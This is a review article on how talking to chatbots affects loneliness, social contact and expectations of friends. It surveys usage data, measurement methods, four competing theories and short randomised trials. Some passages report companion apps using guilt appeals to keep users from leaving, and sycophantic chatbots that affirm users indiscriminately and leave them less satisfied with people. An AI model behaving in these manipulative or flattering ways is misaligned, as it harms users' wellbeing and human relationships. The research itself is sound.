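# Long-term psychological effects of talking to AI chatbots on how people think about and behave towards other people

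## Who talks to chatbots, and what a lasting effect would be

A chatbot is a computer program that holds open-ended conversations in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which have learned from large amounts of text how to continue it plausibly. People use companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI for friendship, romance or emotional support. They use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT mainly for tasks and information, although some also confide in them. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether talking to chatbots changes how lonely people are, how they treat and judge others, what they believe, and how well they can tell who is human.

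OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Most experiments since then have lasted two to five weeks, and the longest observational studies follow people for about twelve months, so "long-term" in most of this literature means weeks or months.

### What people use chatbots for

OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December it put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion, the Chinese news site DoNews reported, citing Bloomberg. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*.

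Most of what people type is mundane. Chatterji and colleagues sorted over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic in 2025. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of messages, information-seeking 24.4%, writing 23.9%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, according to the summary by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. A Harvard Business Review article had named "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI, but its author worked from posts on Reddit and Quora, as one of Chatterji's co-authors points out in the newsletter forklightning. ChatGPT users send over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so 1.9% would be roughly 48 million messages a day about relationships or personal reflection.

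Counting people gives a different result from counting messages. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, matched to the census, taken before a month-long trial of chatbots that act as if they want a bond with the user. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, emotional support or social interaction; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among everyone who had used AI this way, 68% went to general-purpose assistants and 5% to a program made for companionship. Young people and heavy users of AI were much more likely to have done so.

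American figures are lower. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support. Part of the gap is probably due to the wording of the question, since the British researchers also counted "social interaction". Their respondents had also volunteered to talk to an AI for a month, which may have attracted people who already liked doing so. The 33% is best read as a high estimate of occasional use.

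The 1.9% and the 33% are compatible because someone who asks for recipes and spreadsheet formulas all year, and about a break-up one night, belongs to the 33% but adds almost nothing to the 1.9%. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns among 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Only a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes, yet relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of their conversation topics.

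Estimates for teenagers vary more widely, largely because researchers define "companion" differently. The child-safety advocacy group Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that nearly three in four American teens had used an AI companion (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*). Its definition, which Robb reproduces in a presentation of the survey, excluded homework helpers but included programs for chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind", so ChatGPT would count. A third of the same teens used companions for social interaction and relationships, and 12% for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

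In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In November 2025, about one in five people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The share was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026).

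The next spring, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Two-thirds had used chatbots, and 37% of those who used any AI, or roughly 32% of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of the children who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Across these surveys, between an eighth and a third of young Americans have taken personal matters to a chatbot. The higher figures come from the later surveys, so some of the difference may be due to growing use.

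The highest figure deserves the most caution. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The students came from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled with the foundation (Jed Foundation, 2026), so they are not a nationally representative sample.

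### Why people respond socially to a machine

People confided in computers long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using a few simple rules. It picked out keywords in what someone typed and turned the sentence into a question, so a complaint about one's mother might bring back an invitation to talk about one's family. ELIZA had no knowledge of the subjects it asked about. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

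In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested this kind of observation in experiments, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one, people completed a session on a computer and then rated how well it had done, either on the same machine, on a second machine or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, much as people soften criticism to someone's face, although participants denied they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass argued that language, turn-taking and a familiar role such as "tutor" are enough to trigger social habits, whether or not people believe the machine has feelings.

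That response may fade with familiarity. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment for a 2023 paper, people no longer treated desktop computers this way. But chatbots give far more social cues than a 1990s desktop did, and Kirk and colleagues remark that users still often say "please" and "thank you" to them. It is unknown whether years of use will weaken or strengthen the response.

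### Four meanings of "effect"

Headlines about what chatbots "do to people" run together four findings that need separate evidence.

One kind of effect is a change in mood straight after a chat. Researchers can measure it in an afternoon by asking people how they feel before and after. The change is real, but it does not predict much about longer-term effects. Surgo Health, a research company, studied young Americans who were struggling with their mental health, 12% of whom had used generative AI for support. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that short-term relief was common among these users but did not reliably lead to good experiences over time.

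To study change over weeks, researchers measure loneliness, or the time people spend with friends, at the start and end of a period of regular use. Such a change can build up from conversations that each seemed harmless. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "longitudinal effects" only for impacts that grow, or only appear, as use goes on. This excludes a lift in mood that is strongest on the first day and then shrinks.

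Neither finding shows whether a change lasts after people stop using chatbots. Suppose a man phones his sister less because he now talks his problems over with a chatbot. If he loses access and starts phoning her again, the effect lasted only as long as the habit. If they have drifted apart in the meantime, or he now finds her advice tiresome by comparison, the effect has lasted beyond the habit. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to keep measuring after people stop, and few have done so. In a related study, Zhao and colleagues had regular users give up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the users were free to resume, they were still less lonely than a comparison group. This is evidence about how long the benefit of a break lasts, but it does not show how long the effects of using a chatbot last after someone quits for good.

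Finally, a whole society can change, including people who never use a chatbot. Some of the participants who gave up AI went back to asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues. Those relatives and colleagues had presumably been getting fewer such requests, whether or not they used AI themselves. Expectations could also shift, for instance about how quickly a friend should reply. An experiment that compares users with non-users in the same town will tend to miss these changes because they affect both groups. Mitchell and colleagues therefore assign individual effects to controlled trials and population shifts to field studies.

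### How researchers measure an effect

In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. (The survey counted AI summaries in search results as AI use, which blurs the comparison.) Daily use might make children lonely, lonely children might seek out AI, or something else, such as a change of school, might cause both. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is right. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that the effect runs both ways, with struggling children turning to chatbots, which may then make matters worse.

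Random assignment can separate the effects of chatbots from differences that already existed between people. Researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so each group gets a similar mix of lonely and sociable people and of heavy and light users. Differences that appear afterwards then come from the treatment or from luck. The control group goes through the same weeks and fills in the same questionnaires without the treatment, which shows what would have happened anyway. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for fourteen days and 319 to a control group that gave it up for one day. The control group gave it up for a day so that both groups would experience giving something up, which makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hope to find. A trial could instead give chatbots to people who have never used one, but such people are becoming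 scarce.

Researchers then need to measure loneliness. Asking people directly works poorly because many are reluctant to call themselves lonely, so researchers usually use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose questions cover how often a person feels left out, lacks companionship or has nobody to turn to. In the version that the psychologist Daniel Russell published in 1996, people answer twenty questions on a scale from 1 ("never") to 4 ("always"), for a total between 20 and 80. Kirk and colleagues used an eight-item form. The scale measures how much people miss company rather than how much they have, so someone with two friends can score lower than someone who lives in a crowded house.

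Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose that scores on the twenty-question scale average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, close to what Russell found among American students. If the control group ends a trial at 40 and the group that gave up chatbots ends at 39, the one-point difference divided by 10 gives an effect size of 0.10. Zhao and colleagues found a drop in loneliness of the same size after two weeks.

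A person's score changes by one point if they answer "rarely" instead of "sometimes" to one of the twenty questions. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had given up chatbots would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, so this one is very small. But a one-point average change could mean one point for everybody, or ten points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest, and the second would matter much more to a doctor.

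Every such figure is also an estimate from a limited number of people, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true effect. Zhao and colleagues' reported statistics imply an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations for the drop in loneliness they found, assuming a conventional two-sided test. The interval narrowly excludes zero, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to about twice the headline figure.

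Intervals matter just as much when a trial finds no significant effect. In the British trial, a month with chatbots that sought a bond, compared with chatbots that avoided one, changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out all but tiny average differences between the two kinds of chatbot over that month. A trial with forty people might also report "no significant effect" with an interval from −0.6 to 0.6, which would be compatible with substantial harm, substantial benefit or neither.

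## Four views of what chatbots do to their users

Researchers who agree on how to measure loneliness still expect different results, because they disagree about what people are doing when they talk to a chatbot. Some think people spend time with chatbots and confide in them instead of friends and relatives. Others think chatbots provide company to people who had none. Sceptics reply that lonely users were lonely before they signed up, and that chatbots have almost no effect on average. More recently, some researchers have proposed that users see their friends as often as before but enjoy it less, because a chatbot has changed what they expect from a conversation.

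### Replacement

Displacement is the theory that time or help from a chatbot replaces time or help from other people. Someone who has talked through a worry with a chatbot, for example, may never raise it with a sister or a friend. Researchers first developed the theory for the internet, and *Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* explains its two parts. Solitary entertainment online takes time away from being with people offline, and online conversation mostly builds ties with acquaintances, who do less for well-being than close friends and family.

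The theory became famous through a study of 169 people in 73 Pennsylvania households during their first one to two years online. Robert Kraut, a social psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues found that heavier internet use was associated with less talk among family members at home, a shrinking social circle, and rising loneliness and depression. They called their 1998 paper *Internet paradox* because these changes occurred even though people used the internet largely to communicate. Email seemed to be a poor substitute for time together. According to an account from the publisher ABC-CLIO, time spent emailing someone did not make participants feel closer to that person, but time spent face to face did. The New York Times put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

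Sherry Turkle, a psychologist and ethnographer at MIT, came to a similar worry by watching people with machines that acted as if they had feelings. Her *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* starts with toys such as the Tamagotchi, a digital creature in a plastic egg that needed feeding, and with Paro, a robot seal made as a companion for elderly people. Even these simple exchanges led people to believe the object cared for them, and to care for it in return. Chatbots are far more persuasive. In June 2024 Turkle gave a talk at her college reunion warning that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone, and demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice. Over the next few days, her classmates asked her to help them put it on their phones.

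Turkle argues that talking to someone face to face is risky, because the other person may disagree, lose interest or need something. In her fieldwork in homes, schools and workplaces, people wanted above all to avoid that stress, so in the 2010s they moved from talk to text, and now some are moving from text to machines. She thinks people learn to put themselves in someone else's place by dealing with these difficulties, so those who avoid them lose the practice. In her view, a chatbot can offer only "pretend empathy", since it has no stake in the conversation and no life that the user is part of. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle (2026) argues that people who let a chatbot be their best friend, lover or therapist come to accept a performance of love as enough.

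Turkle's evidence is four decades of interviews and observation. It explains well why chatbots attract people, but it cannot show how many of those people would otherwise have phoned a friend.

Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao, students in Diyi Yang's laboratory at Stanford, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chats. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated sessions centred on emotional and social support. According to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), intensive use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, and most strongly among those who had come for companionship.

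Zhang compares these chats to a "social snack", which eases loneliness but doesn't provide what lasting emotional health requires. The danger is that people with few friends turn to a chatbot, see even fewer people, feel lonelier and go back to the chatbot. This cycle is only a guess, because the survey took place at a single point in time.

The group later looked for the middle step of that circle, the loss of human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, on average twelve months apart. At the second survey, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time in person only in the second survey, so they cannot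 show that it fell.

De Freitas (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion chatbots act as if they need looking after. This, as well as the comfort they give, may draw people away from each other. An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them used tactics such as guilt appeals when someone tried to leave. A user who feels responsible for a chatbot may give it care that would otherwise have gone to a parent, a friend or a pet. De Freitas predicts that guilt and a sense of responsibility will be associated with the loss of human contact, even after researchers allow for how much comfort people get.

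Email and social media carried messages between people, so an hour spent on them could still be an hour with a friend, whereas a chatbot takes the friend's place in the conversation. People who fear that chatbots will replace friends therefore have a good answer to the objection that the internet raised the same fear. Zhang and colleagues add that when someone turns to a companion chatbot, the friend loses a conversation too. They call this prospect "chatting alone", after *Bowling Alone*, the political scientist Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch dispute that the earlier alarm was false. In their introduction to After Babel's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts*, they call social media a disaster and note that many of the same companies now build chatbots for children.

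### Support for people who have nobody else

Some people who talk to a chatbot in the middle of the night have nobody to ring, so the chatbot is not displacing anyone. In *Social Snacks*, the research institute Data & Society draws on its interviews with people who use chatbots for mental health support. Some could not afford therapy, while others feared judgement or did not want to burden their friends. A man called Trevor, who had created an AI girlfriend with his $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription, joked that she was a "diet girlfriend". He did not think she could replace a person, but he thought she made things easier for people who cannot find one. Data & Society doubts that this kind of companionship can sustain anyone for long and objects to companies profiting from loneliness, but it accepts that for many users the alternative is isolation.

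Psychologists use attachment theory to explain why a chatbot might help its users. They first developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and the adults who look after them. It holds that a close figure is a "safe haven" that people turn to in distress and a "secure base" that gives them the confidence to take risks. De Freitas argues that companion chatbots can be both. In experiments lasting up to a week, he and his colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness for a while, mainly because people felt heard.

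If a chatbot is also a secure base, its users should become bolder with other people. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 18% of teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interaction. De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative part of his case. Supporters hope chatbots will lead people towards one another, an effect of technology that researchers call "stimulation".

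Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, looked for evidence that Replika stimulated human relationships among 1,006 adult students who had used it for more than a month. They collected the data in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. At the time, Replika combined text from a language model with scripted dialogue, some of it written by clinical psychologists, and referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. The students filled in questionnaires on loneliness and social support and answered thirteen open questions. The researchers sorted the open answers into categories.

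Ninety per cent of the students counted as lonely, compared with 53% in earlier surveys of American students, although 90% also felt they had medium or high support from other people. About half used Replika as a friend. About 18% described something like therapy, and 24% said it had changed their behaviour or thinking for the better, while 37% reported no benefit. Thirty students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% said the app had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither.

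The paper's comparison group is the 976 Replika users who did not mention an averted suicide, so the study had no group of non-users. The survey also missed everyone who had tried the app and given up within a month, perhaps because it did nothing for them or made things worse. It therefore cannot show whether Replika attracted lonely students or made students lonely. The 23% and 8% figures rely on students' own judgements of cause and effect, which most did not offer. The thirty accounts of averted suicide deserve to be taken seriously as testimony, but nobody knows what those students would have done without the app, and a survey of current users could not reveal whether it had harmed as many others. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias.

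Other supporters question whether chatbots compete with people at all. According to self-expansion theory, people seek closeness partly to grow, by making a partner's knowledge and outlook partly their own. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) applied the theory to 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them with general-purpose assistants. It sorted them by their answers into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who felt an intimate bond with it. Practical and emotional use went together. People could also have a deep companionship with an AI without believing that it had a mind, which weakens the suspicion that they have simply been fooled.

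In the same data, the sense of being cared for and belonging rose steadily from the most detached group to the most intimate one, but loneliness hardly varied, which is awkward for supporters. Perhaps an AI meets a need for closeness in the moment without changing the rest of a person's social life. The most attached users may also have started out the loneliest and improved, which a single survey could not detect.

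*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a short study that surveyed Chinese students three times, found both help and harm. Students who felt supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. Among students with plenty of support from people, chatbot support was more strongly linked to lower loneliness and less strongly linked to anxiety. Supporters of chatbots expect the opposite, that chatbots will do the most good for people who have nobody else.

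Supporters can reply to the sceptics that averages are the wrong measure, because a chatbot that prevented a few suicides and did nothing for everyone else would barely change average mood.

### Selection and small effects

Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, found that people with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and confided more in them. Surveys would therefore show that companion users are lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

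A chatbot's effects may also depend on the user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that the effect on people's relationships with each other depended on how much they anthropomorphised the chatbot, that is, attributed human qualities such as feelings to it. People who wanted social connection did this more. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, similarly concludes that the same system intensified whatever emotional state the user was already in, so some people did better and others worse. Thirty interviews cannot show how common each outcome is, but they show how the average effect could be near zero even when some individual effects are not.

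Past scares about new media also support the sceptics. Hall (2024) notes in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* that radio serials, comic books, the cinema and arcade games all once seemed undeniably harmful to the young. In a 2020 study discussed in The Philosophical Salon, the psychologist Amy Orben calls this pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", after the man in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill for ever.

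For example, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) followed 208 participants from Kraut's own project for three years and found that the bad effects had faded. Among 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998 and 1999, internet use generally went with more communication and better well-being. But the gains went mainly to extraverts and people with plenty of support, while introverts and people with little support did worse. This difference would fit the view of those who fear replacement, who worry most about people with few friends.

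Researchers have studied social media far more than chatbots, and Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, thinks the evidence shows that social media don't cause most of the harms they are blamed for. A review that pooled 226 studies with 275,728 participants found an average correlation of 0.01 between social media use and well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In studies that followed people over time, low well-being tended to come before heavier use. One study tracked 84,000 people in the United Kingdom from 2011 to 2018 and found this order in every age group, though among some adolescents heavier use also came before a decline in well-being.

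There is little support for displacement in the same literature. People who gave up social media for a few weeks mostly browsed the internet, worked, did housework or watched television instead. In an eight-year study of Norwegian children and adolescents, those who used social media more went on to spend more time with friends offline. Time spent face to face has fallen steadily in the United States, Britain and Australia, but the decline began well before social media, according to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022). In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, Hall and Liu (2022) distinguish trends in a population from changes in individuals. A country's social media use can rise while visits between friends decline, even if nobody has replaced one with the other.

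Much of this evidence comes from Facebook use among American college students, as Hall acknowledges, and it may not apply to a program that replies to its users. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some people who gave up AI went back to asking other people for help, whereas people who left social media mostly turned to other screens. This is one sign that the evidence does not carry over. Sceptics can point out, however, that loneliness fell very little in that trial.

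They can say the same of the twelve-month study of Character.AI users. For each standard deviation of intensity, reduced time in person explained a difference in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations, which would be too small to notice in any one person's life.

Hall and the Stanford group disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hall also suggests that social media may be a "social snack" for people who are low or lonely, distracting them without meeting their need for connection. He cites a finding that people who used social media to cope with loneliness during the pandemic became lonelier over time, even allowing for how often they saw others in person or on video. But he insists that failing to relieve loneliness is not the same as causing harm. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a substitute leaves people as lonely as before or makes them lonelier.

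### Changed standards

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots may change the standard by which people judge company. This could leave someone less content with their friends even if they spend just as much time together. To feel understood by a friend, a person has to explain the problem, risk embarrassment, and put up with the friend getting it wrong at first. A chatbot can give the same feeling almost immediately, especially if it is sycophantic, meaning it tends to affirm a user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it. After enough of these conversations, the person may begin to see the ordinary effort of friendship as a fault in the friend.

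The theory holds only if chatbots compete with friends to provide what people want from friendship. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted from each, people valued care and recognition much more from those close to them than from an AI, and practical advice about equally from both. Yet a sycophantic chatbot gave people more care and recognition than a neutral one did. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with others.

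People became less satisfied as the chatbot came closer to matching the understanding they got from the people in their lives. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the drop. This suggests that people were comparing the chatbot with the people they knew, rather than using it to escape from them. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from its answers, so it was probably less agreeable than any chatbot people normally use.

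Selection is not a plausible explanation for this result, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. The change was also not concentrated among people with weak social ties, where the vicious circle would lead us to expect it. Hours of socialising did not change, which Ibrahim and colleagues take as a sign that people's perception of company had shifted but their behaviour had not. They leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. They respond to the objection that such effects are small by arguing that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users.

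Turkle also writes about expectations, but she fears that people are becoming satisfied with less, and that they expect "more from technology and less from each other". Ibrahim and colleagues fear that people will expect more of each other than any friend can give. Lowered expectations should make people easier to please in company, and raised expectations should make them harder to please. The three-week result fits raised expectations better, though three weeks may be too short to show the decline Turkle describes.

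Zhang and colleagues suggest that changed standards could also lead people to choose the chatbot over friends, once the give and take of friendship starts to feel like hard work. If so, unchanged hours after three weeks would be an early stage of the same process. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that a chatbot that remembers everything about its user could have a similar effect even without flattery, because the user would never have to explain anything twice.

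### Where the views part

More than one of these views could be right, each about different people. A chatbot might comfort a housebound widower, deprive a shy student of practice in making friends, and leave most users unchanged. The average effect across all of them would be small, which would seem to support the sceptics. To tell the views apart, researchers need to know how lonely and sociable people were beforehand, and then look at several outcomes together.

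Loss of human contact is hard to measure. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* used a questionnaire that asked people whether AI now took up some of the time they used to spend with friends and family. The answers record what people believe caused the change in their habits, but the cause is in dispute. Diaries from before and after people start using chatbots would be better evidence. Researchers can test attachment by asking people how sad they would be to lose a chatbot, a reaction they call separation distress. They can also look for carry-over, a change in how someone treats or judges other people that comes from dealing with chatbots.

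Friends and relatives can correct a person's beliefs by disagreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues note that someone whose judgement a flattering chatbot has distorted can still hear honest disagreement from them. The person loses that correction if chatbots replace those friends and relatives, or make their disagreement seem like a lack of understanding.

Turkle says that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception" (quoted in Cooperman's 2026 essay *Artificial Intimacy*). But the students in the Replika survey were not simply deceived, since 90% called Replika human-like, 62% called it software, and only 14% held a single belief about what it was.

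People who hold the four views have written far more about loneliness than about beliefs or the ability to tell humans from machines, so the last two rows of the table are mostly inferences from the mechanisms.

| Point of disagreement | Replacement | Support | Selection and small effects | Changed standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of cause | Use reduces contact with people and makes users lonelier, and loneliness then increases use | Loneliness leads to use, and use relieves it | Loneliness leads to use, and use changes loneliness very little | Use lowers satisfaction with other people, even for users with good friendships |
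| Loss of human contact | Time with people and requests for their help fall, and recover at least partly when use stops | Isolated users lose nothing, and some see more of other people | Little or none; chatbots mostly take time from other media | Time with people holds steady at first, while enjoyment of it falls |
| Attachment | Grows with use and competes with human ties | Comforts people and gives them confidence to approach others | Forms mainly in people who already wanted connection | Grows as a chatbot comes to rival friends at making users feel understood |
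| Carry-over to other people | Empathy and patience weaken for lack of practice | Rehearsal improves social confidence and skill | No detectable change on average | Other people seem harder work and less understanding |
| Beliefs | Mistaken beliefs last longer because fewer people challenge them | Users reflect more and gain another point of view | Existing beliefs largely persist | Users take disagreement as a failure to understand them |
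| Judgement of who is human | Users accept a performance of feeling, so the difference matters less to them | Users know that they are talking to software and bond with it anyway | No lasting change; prior tendencies to anthropomorphise explain most differences | Users can tell people from machines but judge people by a machine's standard |

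## What happens to people who are given a chatbot for a few weeks

The four views make different predictions about people who are assigned to talk to a chatbot. In a handful of trials lasting from fifteen minutes to six weeks, researchers have randomly assigned people to use one. People usually feel less lonely just after a chat. After two or three weeks, though, researchers have found no clear difference in loneliness between people who chatted every day and people who wrote a daily sentence or played word games.

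### Relief within minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked online workers to spend fifteen minutes chatting to a chatbot or another worker, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot group's average fell from 33.5 to 26.8, a standardised effect of 0.25, and the group that talked to a person improved by almost the same amount (0.24). YouTube made little difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

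Each group had only 37 to 58 people because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a check question. The results were similar when they included those people. The chatbot matched a chat with a paid stranger, which is much easier to match than a chat with a friend.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots that ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4, with different instructions. In fifteen minutes, a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a program that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar left it unchanged. The companion's drop exceeded the restricted program's by 0.50 standard deviations, based on the spread of people's changes in loneliness. The 0.25 figure is based on the spread of their loneliness scores, which is wider. Calculated that way, the companion's effect was 0.30.

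People who answer the same loneliness questions twice in 15 minutes may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that asked about loneliness only at the end, and the benefit remained.

They also followed people for a week. Of those who completed all seven days, 314 chatted for fifteen minutes a day with a GPT-4 chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and 362 only rated their loneliness once a day. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during a chat (an effect of 0.20), and it fell on all seven days. The abstract concludes that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week".

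People felt less lonely in the minutes after each chat, but the benefit did not build up. Between the second day and the fifth, average loneliness after a chat fell from 32.9 to 28.9, and in the group without a chatbot it fell by the same four points, from 37.1 to 33.1. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-in itself caring.

By their figures, people scored about 5.5 points lower on loneliness after chatting than the group without a chatbot. The chat itself had lowered their score by 5.9 points, so they must have been about as lonely before each chat as people who had no chatbot, and any relief from the day before had gone.

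More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than out of the other group (14%), probably because chatting took twenty minutes a day and the ratings took one or two. The results held when the researchers included the dropouts.

### Loneliness after two to six weeks

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial, run by UBC psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, that also offered human company. They recruited 296 first-semester students, who had just left their friends and families and were at high risk of loneliness. For two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day. A second texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence a day about their lives. All three used Discord, a messaging app, and filled in the UCLA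 Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups. If these students' scores resembled those of Russell's American students (average 40, standard deviation 10), the falls would be about 0.36 and 0.08 standard deviations. By this rough conversion, the effect of a texting partner is well above most others in this literature.

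Students who used the chatbot Sam reported less negative mood than those who kept a diary, but their positive mood and sense of isolation did not improve, Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*.

De Freitas raises two objections to this comparison. He thinks it unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which would matter because a friend who forgets everything is a poor friend. According to Li's interview, the team built in a memory, so Sam could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days earlier. De Freitas also objects that the students had briefly met their partners face to face before they started texting, a meeting that Metko describes too in a newsletter summary of the paper. The partners also shared a campus and a stage of life. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a possible new friend, and it is weaker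 evidence about strangers in general than its headlines suggest.

Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbot companions might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults. The team also reports no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports a three-week trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play the New York Times's word games for at least ten minutes a day. People sent in screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task 6.6 days a week. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broad measure of social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

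However, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.3 standard deviations either way. The trial could have detected a large effect on loneliness, but it would probably have missed one of 0.10 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found when they had regular users give up AI.

On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company than the game players, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with less than 1.5, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people. But the questions were about wanting "someone to talk to right now", and a Replika user might have had Replika in mind. Chatting may also have reminded people of company they were missing.

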